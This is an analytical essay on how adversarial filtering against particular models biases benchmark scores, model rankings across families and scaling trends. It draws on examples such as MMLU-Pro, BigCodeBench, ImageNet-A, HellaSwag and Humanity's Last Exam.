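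A filter model's weakness can lie partly in particular subjects. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had a linguist label the kinds of reasoning needed for all 3,200 items in ANLI's development sets, which the builders collected in the same way as the test sets. Reasoning about numbers mattered in 40.8% of items in round 1, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. This pattern fits their account, in which writers learn that numbers fool the filter model and write more such items, until a later filter model has trained on enough of them to be fooled less often. Round 3 also drew on a wider range of texts, which may explain some of the fall. A model with no special trouble with numbers would have an advantage over BERT on round 1, whatever its general ability.

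### One vote on a panel

Bartolo and colleagues concluded from their retraining results that builders might do better to use several filter models at once. With a panel, each member's vote determines the outcome for only some items, and we can identify them. Li proves in a few steps that a member's own vote never helps that member.

Suppose a panel of eight models keeps an item if at most four of them solve it. We replace one member, M, with an outside model, U, leave the other seven unchanged, and go through the full pool item by item.

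1. If M and U both solve the item, or both fail it, the count is the same as before and so is the outcome.
2. If they disagree but no more than three of the other seven solve the item, it stays in either case. If five or more of the seven solve it, it goes in either case.
3. If they disagree and exactly four of the seven solve it, the last seat decides. The item stays if the model in that seat fails it and goes if that model solves it.

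Only items of the third kind change status. While M is voting, the kept set includes some of these that M failed and U solved. Once U has the seat, those items leave, and the items that enter instead are ones that M solved and U failed. M sheds wrong answers and gains right ones, so its score rises or stays where it is. Written out,

M's gain = [e × s + l × (1 − s)] / n

where n is the number of items kept with M's vote, e is how many of those leave when U takes the seat, l is how many enter, and s is M's score on the new set. None of these can be negative, and s cannot exceed 1. This works because M's votes are also its scored answers.

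Suppose that with M voting, the panel keeps 400 items, of which M solves 100 (25%) and U solves 130 (32.5%). If U votes instead of M, the benchmark loses 20 items that only U solves of the two and gains 12 that only M solves. M now solves 112 of 392 (28.6%) and U solves 110 (28.1%), so U's 7.5-point lead becomes a half-point lead for M. When a panel member is compared with an outsider, the member's penalty for voting and the outsider's benefit from not voting add up.

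A single filter model is a panel of one, so its result alone determines whether each item is kept. In the 1,000-item example, filtering with the outside model instead would raise the original filter model's recorded score from 0% to 60%.

### How large the own-vote penalty is

The algebra gives the direction of the penalty but not its size. Li measured the size on archived results for BigCodeBench and MMLU. He drew 100 random panels of each size, applied the rule that each benchmark's filter had used, and replaced members with models outside the panel from other model lines. Any replacement can make the kept set a little easier or harder, so he took the member's score when it was replaced and subtracted its score when the same outside model replaced a different member.

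| Benchmark | Penalty with 8 voters | Penalty with the largest panel |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 4.07 points | 0.39 points (96 voters) |
| MMLU | 6.48 points | 1.03 points (64 voters) |

On BigCodeBench, the penalty was close to 35 points divided by the number of voters, from 4 voters to 96, or about 9 points with four voters. We would expect roughly this pattern, because a vote matters only when the other votes total exactly the threshold, and with more voters there are more other possible totals. On MMLU, the penalty was almost 10 points with four voters but shrank more slowly as voters were added. These panels were random, and builders don't choose theirs at random, so the figures are more useful for estimating the rough size of the penalty than for correcting scores on a particular benchmark.

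A model's penalty is larger when related models are also on the panel. When Li replaced a member together with the other voters from its model line, the MMLU penalty with 64 voters was about 1.7 points instead of 1.03. Related models that did not vote can also be penalized.

### What remains when the answers are new

Most readers will be comparing scores from new answers, for which the proof gives no guarantee. Li tested this case with BigCodeBench's two prompt formats, a detailed specification of each task and a shorter request in plain language. Panels of eight models voted using their answers to the detailed version. Members lost 4.05 points on those answers, but only 1.24 points on their answers to the short version, which were not used in the vote. Across panels of 4 to 64 members, and with the formats swapped, the second loss was always 31% to 34% of the first.

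A general change in difficulty does not explain the remaining third, because panel members still lost 1.22 points relative to ten models that took the same tests but voted in neither panel. Some of the other two-thirds must be luck, as in the 1,000-item example, and some may come from failures that depend on how a task is worded. With only one run per model and format, the data can't separate the two.

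The average handicap was similar for the real MMLU-Pro panel, but it varied widely between voters. For five of the eight voters, Li had answers to the original MMLU questions from runs that were not used in the voting. He matched each voter with uninvolved models of similar accuracy on all the questions, then measured how much further it fell behind them on the questions MMLU-Pro kept. The average shortfall was 1.68 points, and none of 53,130 groups of five uninvolved models had one that large.

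| MMLU-Pro voter | Extra shortfall on retained questions |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 5.36 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.02 points |
| Mistral-7B | about 1 point |
| Gemma-7B | about 1 point |
| Yi-6B | −1.06 points (it did better) |

Llama 2 had four of the eight votes, which may be why its two models are at the top. But Yi had two votes, more than Mistral or Gemma, and Yi-6B came out ahead of its comparison models. MMLU-Pro's later review of the questions could also have contributed to any of these figures.

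The evidence for a handicap is weaker on the questions as MMLU-Pro released them, with up to ten options each. Six voters fell short by an average of 1.57 points, and resampling the questions gave a range of 0.63 to 2.60. But 687 of 5,005 groups of six uninvolved models, about one in seven, did at least as badly. A handicap of a point or two is plausible for MMLU-Pro's voters, but ordinary differences between models could also produce a gap of that size.

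## Comparing models from different families

Filter models quickly become outdated, so most comparisons on an older filtered benchmark are between newer models that were not used in the filtering. The filtering can still favour one of these models over the other, because their mistakes may not be equally similar to the filter model's.

### How a filter separates equal models

As the first section showed, a model's score on the kept set depends on how many errors it shares with the filter model. For example, the filter model A and two models from outside its family, B and C, might each solve 700 of 1,000 items. The builder keeps the 300 items that A failed. B's errors are unrelated to A's, so B fails about 90 of those 300, while C fails 200.

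| Model | Solved among the 700 removed | Solved among the 300 kept | Score on full pool | Score on kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 490 | 210 | 70% | 70% |
| C | 600 | 100 | 70% | 33% |

C solves 110 more of the removed items than B does, but those items no longer count toward either model's score. If the builder had filtered against a model that makes mistakes similar to B's, C would have scored higher than B.

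Recent studies usually report the correlation between two models' errors, written ρ. It is 0 when the failures are unrelated, and 1 when two equally accurate models fail exactly the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for how often two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ are wrong together:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

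If we put this into the formula from the first section, and the tested model is exactly as accurate as the filter model, most of the terms cancel:

score on kept set = accuracy × (1 − ρ)

C's correlation with A is about 0.52, which gives 0.7 × 0.48, or 33%. After filtering, the gap between two other models with equal accuracy on the full pool is that accuracy times the difference between their correlations with the filter model. Items that are hard for every model raise both correlations, so they lower both scores but have little effect on the gap. A difference of 0.1 in correlation produces a gap of 7 points between models that score 70% on the full pool, and 9 points between models that score 90%.

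### How strongly models share errors

Two studies from 2026 give correlations that we can put into this rule. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true, and compared the probes' errors on false claims. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models from eight families on questions about images.

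| Measurement | ρ within a family | ρ across families | Implied gap at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 | 7 points |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 | 5 points |
| Bugaud, image questions | 0.67 | 0.53 | 10 points |

The last column gives the gap between a relative of the filter model and an outsider when both are as accurate as the filter model. These gaps are rough because a probe's errors are not the same as a model's benchmark answers. The formula also ignores the partial credit given on Bugaud's image questions, and three of the 17 models are fine-tuned versions of the same small Qwen model. Still, by all three estimates, a relative should lose roughly 5 to 10 points more than an outsider under a single filter model.

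Gorbett and colleagues concluded that choosing models from different families does little to prevent shared mistakes. With mass-mean probes, two models wrongly accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within a family and 8.9% across families. With logistic probes, the rate was lower within a family (8.4%) than across families (8.9%). The rate of joint failure depends on the models' individual error rates as well as on the correlation between their errors, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs.

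A difference of 0.9 points matters more on a filtered benchmark than when someone uses one model to check another, because the kept set contains only the filter model's failures. If the filter model fails 20% of the full pool, 0.9 points of the pool become 4.5 points of the kept set.

Family labels don't reliably predict how similar two particular models' errors will be. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model, which come from different developers, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both failed, though they knew of no public link between the two. Filtering a benchmark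 against one of these models would lower the other's score almost as much, and a reader could not predict this from their names.

Kim and colleagues measured how often models chose the same wrong answers on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, they compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against an expected 13%. That leaderboard's 12,032 questions, most with ten options, appear to be MMLU-Pro, so the 42% probably comes from a filtered set. On the same leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8.

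Agreement also rose with accuracy. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for a shared developer. Strong models from rival companies may therefore have more similar errors than weak ones. That could make a filter's effect more even across strong models from other families. The evidence is indirect, however, because a model loses a point on the kept set whenever it fails an item, whether or not it picks the same wrong option as the filter model.

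Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separately measure how often both models fail when at least one does, and how often they then give the same wrong answer. Only the first affects scores on the questions kept after filtering. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, both rates tended to be higher for pairs that built their free-form answers in similar ways, as judged by how much one answer helped a compression program shrink the other. This held after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average rank correlation of about −0.22 between how differently two models built their answers and how often they shared wrong ones. It might still help someone identify a model related to the filter model when the developer doesn't say what the model was trained from.

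Models share some failures because some prompts are hard for most models. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 recent models on groups of four closely related prompts. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts combined produced only 11 failures. A benchmark builder who filtered against almost any of these models would have kept that prompt, and almost every other model would have lost a point on it.

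Models from different developers also make highly correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These are errors in probabilities, so the rule above can't convert the correlations into benchmark scores.

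Models from the same line can also differ considerably in which items are hard for them. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,348 models on the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard, the older reasoning benchmark that BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced. OpenBuddy and Smaug, both trained from Llama 3 70B, were seven correct answers apart, but OpenBuddy was better at adjective order and Smaug at logic puzzles with three objects. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by 17 answers overall, but on one task, one of them did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C.

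Near-ties like these can go either way depending on which items a builder keeps. In an experiment Li describes, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) sorted held-out questions by two features that predicted whether Llama or Qwen descendants would do better. On two benchmarks, they turned a near-tie between the families into a gap of 6 to 11 points, in either direction, by selecting questions that favoured one family. We should expect smaller gaps from most filters, because they favour a family only by accident.

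### Eighteen filter models on four datasets

Phang and colleagues tested how a ranking changes when only the filter model changes. They used two inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and two multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. None of the four had gone through a model-based filter before. They compared 18 models with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which scored from 60.2% to 90.8% on the full MNLI set. They used each model once as the filter for each dataset, then evaluated all 18 on every filtered dataset.

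They used AFLite, the algorithm used to filter WinoGrande, but trained its classifiers only on training items. In each round, the same classifiers also predicted the answers to the evaluation items, and the filter removed every evaluation item whose score reached the threshold. Removals per round were capped only for training items, and the first round usually removed more than half of the evaluation items.

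Phang and colleagues tested separate copies of the models, fine-tuned on the full, unfiltered training data. They trained three copies of each model and averaged the results over three runs of the filter. This design avoids two complications: testing a model on examples selected using its own recorded answers, and training it on filtered data, as happens with WinoGrande.

Stronger filter models produced harder tests for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. On the set filtered with the strongest model, a large DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. Those scores were all within about ten points of each other and not far above the 33% expected from guessing. SNLI showed the same pattern. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed well above chance even with the strongest filters.

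The models' ranking depended on which model had done the filtering, even when Phang and colleagues excluded every case in which the tested model shared a base with the filter model. Strong filter models scrambled the ranking badly on MNLI and SNLI. On the other two datasets, models that were better on the full set still tended to rank higher, but their exact order kept changing. As the first section described, models tested on data filtered against their own base typically fell several places and never rose. The 2022 version of the paper added a method that rewords existing items until a model gets them wrong, and rankings could be unstable with that method too.

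### Family bias or noise

Phang and colleagues discuss two explanations for these unstable rankings. The filter may pick items that suit some models and not others, which would bias the new order. Or it may leave very few items that any model can reliably solve, so that luck decides most of the order.

Chance alone could easily explain changes in rank on MNLI. Suppose 1,000 items survive filtering and 18 models' scores on them are spread evenly between 35% and 45%. Neighbours in the ranking are then about 0.6 points apart. The standard error is about 1.5 points for each score and about 2.2 for the difference between two models with unrelated errors. With another 1,000 items of the same kind, many neighbours would swap. Before filtering, seven of the 18 models scored between 89.1% and 90.8% on the full MNLI set, so a change of less than two points there can make a model fall several places.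 Human annotators had also disagreed about many of the surviving items, which adds more noise.

Luck does not explain the results for models whose own base was used to filter the benchmark. Random shuffling moves models near the top down and models near the bottom up. If luck were the only cause, some of the weaker models should have gained places, and none did. The order also shifted on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores were well above chance. Both explanations probably account for part of the data, but rank changes can't show how much each accounts for.

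### When half the panel comes from one line

Li measured the family effect in points on BigCodeBench. Its tasks require a working program, so guessing adds almost nothing to a model's score.

Li split each of seven model lines into models that could vote and models that never did. For each line, he then built pairs of eight-model panels. One panel in each pair had four models from the line, the same share that Llama 2 had on MMLU-Pro's panel. The second panel kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models of similar ability from lines not yet on the panel. The panels voted with their answers to the detailed version of the tasks, and Li scored the non-voting models on the shorter version.

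A line's non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower on the set kept by the concentrated panel than on the set kept by the spread panel, relative to similar models from lines whose seats had not changed (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). Li detected the effect in six of the seven lines, where it ranged from 0.33 to just under 1 point. For Mistral, the seventh, he estimated an effect of 0.40 points but could not distinguish it from zero. He also could not distinguish Qwen's effect from zero when he enlarged the panel to 16 with half the votes still from Qwen.

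By comparison, panel members lost 1.24 points on new answers in the same format. A model that never voted can lose perhaps half as much as one that did, if its relatives hold many of the votes. The 0.66 points probably understate the full family effect, because the line still had one vote on the spread panel and the figure reflects only the three extra votes.

Spreading the votes shifted a little of the penalty to other lines. Models from the lines that gained a vote lost 0.05 to 0.26 points in six of the seven comparisons and gained 0.08 in the other.

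Li had decided in advance to call any effect under one point "detectable but small", and these effects fall in that range. They are also well below the 5 to 10 points implied by the correlations above, as we would expect, because those figures assume that a single model makes every decision. A panel of eight dilutes each line's influence, even when one line has four votes.

### Which pairs changed order on MMLU-Pro's questions

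MMLU-Pro is a real example of a benchmark filtered by a concentrated panel, and its questions also have a guessing floor. Li scored five of the eight voters and 70 models not derived from any voter, first on all the original MMLU questions and then on those that MMLU-Pro kept. He used the original four-option versions, where guessing earns 25%, and counted the pairs of models in which the leader changed.

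| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Changed order | Expected from random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs among these 75 models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| Both models at 30% or more on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |
| One voter, one model not derived from a voter | 350 | 28 | 0–4 |
| One Llama 2 7B descendant, one model not derived from a voter | 770 | 315 | 1–9 |

The first two rows support the noise reading. Of the 261 pairs that changed order, 254 included at least one model below 30%. Among the 70 models not derived from a voter, 31 scored below 40% on the full set of questions and between 24.2% and 27.3% on the kept questions. Those scores are so close to guessing that ranking the models by them reveals very little. Li also looked for pairs in which one model had a statistically clear lead on the full set and the other had a statistically clear lead on the kept questions.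 He found none among the 2,775 pairs.

Matching the random subsets for difficulty and answer position explains only part of the excess near the floor, as the first section described. But above 30%, where most people would want to use the benchmark, the models' order was about as stable as on a random subset.

After Li added 79 models that other people had trained from the voters, 36 reversals were statistically clear. In every one, the model that fell behind descended from Llama 2 7B or 13B. Chance variation in scores near the floor is unlikely to explain these reversals, because a reversal counted as clear only if the leads in both directions were too large to be chance.

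The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. Its 770 pairs compare only 11 descendants of Llama 2 7B with the 70 models not derived from a voter. These pairs account for 315 of the 375 cases in which a voter's descendant changed places with one of those 70 models. On subsets matched for subject, difficulty and answer position, only 34 to 44 of the same pairs changed places. The other 68 descendants changed places with the 70 models in 60 of 4,760 pairs, or 1.3%.

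The results support both readings, in different parts of the ranking. Many models scoring near chance changed places, but Li could not confirm any reversals among them. Among higher-scoring models, unrelated ones mostly kept their order, and the clear reversals were confined to the Llama 2 family, which had half the votes in the filtering. A comparison of MMLU-Pro scores that includes a Llama 2 descendant therefore deserves much more suspicion than one between two unrelated models that both score well.

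A panel filter does not always have such an effect. Li made the same comparison for BigCodeBench-Hard, whose 148 tasks were also selected by a vote. Of 11,628 model pairs, 935 changed order relative to the full benchmark, compared with 615 to 975 for random subsets of 148 tasks. No reversal was statistically clear. The small number of tasks can account for all the changes.

### How far these results reach

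The main weakness of the MMLU-Pro analysis is again that Li cannot separate the effects of the panel's choices from those of the builders' later review. The reversals are concentrated in the Llama 2 line, which is consistent with an effect of the panel, and it is hard to see why reviewers would have singled out that line. However, the data do not prove that the panel caused the reversals.

The 30% cut-off also calls for caution, because Li chose it after seeing the results. He computed his intervals by resampling questions, not models. The 36 reversals involve closely related models, so they are better read as one finding about Llama 2 than as 36 separate ones. He had one archived run per model and assigned models to lines by their names, without checking the weights. Eight of the 70 supposedly unrelated models belong to a voter's wider family, although they do not descend from the voter.

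Random guessing also scores lower on the released benchmark, which has ten options per question. It earns about 10%, so weak models may not bunch together as they did on the four-option versions.

How much of this applies to current models is less clear. Phang and colleagues mostly tested BERT-style models that had to be fine-tuned for each task, and they left out GPT-3 and similar systems. Li's MMLU results come from an archived leaderboard on which many models scored barely above chance. His BigCodeBench panels were again random, which a benchmark builder's would not be.

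### A filter that keeps what models get right

The direction of the bias depends on what the filter keeps. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Japanese benchmark that tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests. Liu and colleagues started with 3,350 requests, each of which would break one of 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Five models responded to them: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3. Liu and colleagues kept the 1,935 requests that at least two models refused.

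Refusing is the correct response on this benchmark, so the filter keeps items that the panel got right, which may give the panel's families an advantage. Exchanging right and wrong also reverses Li's result about a member's own vote. If the benchmark scored the same answers that the filter used, a vote could only help the model that cast it. But the benchmark scores different answers, because Liu and colleagues turned the requests into three-turn conversations and had two other models rate each reply for safety from 1 to 10.

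They tested for the bias by comparing 15 models from the panel's five families with three models from elsewhere, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2.

| Family | Models | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Outside the panel's families | 3 | 6.17 |

Only Claude and GPT scored well above the outsiders, while Gemini and DeepSeek scored below them. A test that treated each model as one observation found no significant difference between insiders and outsiders (p = 0.30). One model, Claude Sonnet 4, both voted and was tested. It scored 9.06, lower than Claude Opus 4.1, which had not voted and scored 9.36. Liu and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect real differences in safety rather than familiarity with the filter.

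That may well be true, but a test with only three outsiders is too weak to establish it, because it could easily miss a real advantage. The 15 models lead the outsiders by about 1.1 points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 2.11, which just excludes zero. We can also conclude little from Opus scoring higher than Sonnet, because Opus may be safer by a margin larger than any advantage Sonnet got from its vote. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and say they cannot rule out a remaining effect of the filter.

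The larger problem is that a family's raw score reflects both its safety and any help from the filter. A better test would also score the models on the 1,415 requests that the filter discarded. If Claude's lead over the outsiders were much larger on the kept requests, the filter would be a plausible cause. Li's comparison of MMLU-Pro's voters with similar models uses much the same method. People would first have to check which discarded requests deserve a refusal, since some may not.

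Liu and colleagues also checked whether models did better on conversations written by their own family, after adjusting for each model's average and each question's difficulty. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by Claude, which could partly hide any advantage they got from the panel's votes.

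## Reading a scaling trend on a filtered benchmark

A scaling trend is a line through the scores of models that differ in size, training compute, release date or some other stand-in for ability. People use these trends to judge how fast AI is improving and whether abilities appear gradually or suddenly. Filtering can make gradual improvement look sudden, because it keeps the scores of models weaker than the filter model near the floor and widens the score differences among stronger ones.

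### How a filter bends a straight line

Suppose the items in a full pool range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1, and a model of ability a solves every item easier than a. A model of ability 0.6 scores 60% on the full pool, a model of ability 0.7 scores 70%, and a chart of scores against ability is a straight line. A builder now filters against a model of ability 0.7 and keeps only the items harder than 0.7. For every model above that level,

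score on kept set = (a − 0.7) / 0.3

and every model at or below it scores 0%. A model of ability 0.8 scores 33%, and one of ability 0.9 scores 67%. On the full pool, each step of 0.1 in ability added 10 points. On the kept set, the steps up to 0.7 add nothing and each later step adds 33 points, about 3.3 times as much. Someone who saw only this chart would think that progress had been stuck for a long time and then took off, though the models improved at a steady rate throughout.

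Above the filter model's ability, scores rise in larger steps because real gains are counted over fewer items. The slope there equals the full-pool slope divided by the share of the pool that the filter model fails, so a stronger filter model gives a sharper bend. If the filter model had an ability of 0.9, it would fail a tenth of the pool, and the line above it would be ten times as steep as on the full pool. A guessing floor raises the flat part of the line, for example to 25%, but doesn't move the bend.

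This example assumes that all models find the same items hard. Real models also make mistakes of their own, which make the bend less sharp. Suppose only half of the items follow the common order of difficulty. On the other half, each model is as accurate as before, but its failures are independent of other models' failures.

| Ability (and score on full pool) | Kept set, all items in a common order | Kept set, half in a common order | Kept set, unrelated errors |
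|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.7 (outside model) | 0% | 35% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 57% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 78% | 90% |

In the third column, each step in ability adds 5 points up to 0.7 and about 22 points after it. The errors of two models of ability 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.5 in this column, close to the 0.53 that Bugaud measured between families on image questions. At a correlation of 0.3, nearer to what Gorbett and colleagues found with their probes, each step would add 7 points up to 0.7 and 17 after it. So on a benchmark filtered against a single model, we should usually expect a visible bend in the trend, but not scores that stay at zero and then jump.

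The filter model doesn't belong on any of these lines, because a trend that starts with its score starts too low. If a family's larger models share more errors with the filter model than its smaller ones do, the line can even slope downwards. The next section covers this case.

### The bend in ImageNet-A

The clearest observed case comes from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues used two classifiers, one fine-tuned on the test's 200 object classes and one whose answers were restricted to those classes. They also dropped misclassified photographs if either classifier gave the correct answer more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 photographs for each type of mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a lynx, and chose clear pictures by hand.

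Very few of the photographs collected made it into ImageNet-A. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter and 1,452 remained after the cap, and the team picked 80 of those. The finished set has 7,500 photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people identify about 90% of them correctly. They contrast their method with the usual filters for language benchmarks, which remove the easiest items but leave those of middling difficulty. ImageNet-A has only the hardest items, so its scaling trend should bend sharply.

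In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted the ImageNet-A scores of 204 image models against their accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 kinds of object. The models ranged from early networks such as AlexNet to recent ones trained on far more data. Those less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on the ordinary photographs came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues call this bend in the trend a "knee".

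The invented example implies a jump of about this size for a filter model that gets 90% of ordinary photographs right. The match is only rough because the candidate photographs came from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where a ResNet-50 would not have exactly the same accuracy as on the standard test.

The same models follow a much smoother trend on ImageNetV2, which researchers built by repeating the original ImageNet test set's collection process without filtering against a model. Accuracy on the original test predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Early models lose much less accuracy on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet-A, but later models also recover much less. In the best case, training on a huge extra dataset reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Models closed the gap far faster on ImageNet-A, even though early scores made it look like the harder problem.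 Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering "does not necessarily lead to harder distribution shifts".

I would put some weight on two other explanations.

A scaling trend will start flat on any test that is too hard for early classifiers, whether or not a model chose the items. Later classifiers may also have become better at these photographs in particular, and Hendrycks and colleagues did find that improved architectures helped more than extra training data. But the climb begins around ResNet-50's own accuracy, which suggests that the filter shaped the trend. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because Taori and colleagues fitted one line on each side of ResNet-50 and so chose the position of the bend in advance. (Fitting two lines can also serve as a correction, which a later section covers.) A better test would be to filter the same photographs with a stronger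 classifier and see whether the bend moves.

### HellaSwag and ANLI

Taori and colleagues saw a similar pattern in SWAG, where BERT beat the best earlier model by 27 points within two months of publication. They took this as further evidence that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for an existing class of models. SWAG is a less convincing case than ImageNet-A, though, because the LSTM's endings had a recognisable style, and this flaw accounted for a good part of the jump.

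HellaSwag corrected that flaw and remained useful for longer. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on it in 2019. OpenAI reported about 79% for GPT-3 in 2020 and about 95% for GPT-4 in 2023, after which the benchmark could no longer distinguish between leading models.

Experiments on HellaSwag's WikiHow questions suggest how much the filter shaped this history. BERT-Large scored about 22 points lower on questions filtered against itself than on questions filtered against BERT-Base. If the same later models had reached 95% on both versions, the rise from BERT-Large's score would have been 54 points on the first and 32 on the second. That difference would come from the choice of filter, not from progress. It was probably smaller in the released benchmark, after human review.

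ANLI's early results also look like a bend in the scaling trend, but the filter explains less of it. In OpenAI's 2020 results, every version of GPT-3 except the largest scored about 33%, which is chance, even with worked examples in the prompt. The largest scored about 40% on round 3. People wrote ANLI's questions to make BERT and RoBERTa answer wrongly, but only the largest GPT-3 clearly beat chance on RTE too, an older inference test that wasn't written against a model. The smaller versions apparently could not do the task from a prompt at all, so they would have scored near chance on almost any set of inference questions.

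### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a more recent example, and its filter was unusually strict. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that experts submitted questions through a site that first tested each one on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with a written answer went forward only if every model failed it, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if at most one model answered it correctly, to allow for a lucky guess.

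A written-answer question was rejected if any model on the panel answered it correctly, and for questions without an image, four of the six models were OpenAI's. The site logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. Reviewers and organisers reduced these to about 6,000 candidates, and eventually to a public set of 2,500 plus a private one. Prizes of up to $5,000 per question gave contributors a reason to keep trying until they found a question the models could not answer. When a model got the right answer by bad reasoning, the guidelines encouraged contributors to change the question, for instance by adding options.

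The scores since then have risen quickly:

| Date | Model | Score | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | Panel member |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Panel member |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Panel member |
| | o1 | 8.0% | Panel member |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 8.5% | No vote; questions without images only |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | 26.6% | Research agent; earlier version of the exam |
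| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | Highest score at that date |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% with tools |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53% | Refused 9% of the questions |

The deep research score comes from Fortune (2025), and the Gemini 3 score comes from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, which puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. Claude Mythos Preview's results on Phan and colleagues' questions come from a summary of Anthropic's own report on the model. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, and DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reported the figure.

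The conditions behind these scores differ. Deep research works on a question for up to half an hour, whereas the panel answered unaided. Deep research also took a version of the exam with over 3,000 questions. The organisers later removed faulty questions and ones that a web search could easily answer, though they found that removing the searchable ones left scores about the same.

The first few points of the rise are not progress. The panel members had failed nearly all of these questions during filtering, so their scores at release come from a second attempt at the same questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* attributes the scores above zero to inconsistent answers and guessing, and warns that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

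A rough calculation supports that warning. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so a model that guessed on those and failed all the rest would score up to 4.8%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that. We would expect scores below the guessing floor from models used to filter the questions, as with RoBERTa on ANLI. A later model could therefore score a couple of points higher than GPT-4o just by making different mistakes.

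The artificial start can't explain the remaining gap of more than 40 points between o1 and the models of 2026. But the filter has enlarged this gap, and we can estimate very roughly by how much from the number of rejected questions. About 19% of the 70,000 attempts got past the panel, and at least one panel member solved each of the other 81%. If we treat all the attempts as a full pool, and assume that Claude Fable 5 would solve everything that any panel member solved, its 53% on the exam corresponds to about 91% of the pool, which is only about 10 points above the whole panel combined.

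Fable 5's gain over any single model on the panel would be larger, because each model alone solved fewer questions than the panel did together. For example, if o1 alone had solved 60% of the attempts, Fable 5's lead over it would be about 31 points on the pool, compared with 45 on the exam. These numbers are rough, because contributors could rework a question and try again, so the attempts are not a fixed pool, and reviewers discarded most of the questions that got past the models.

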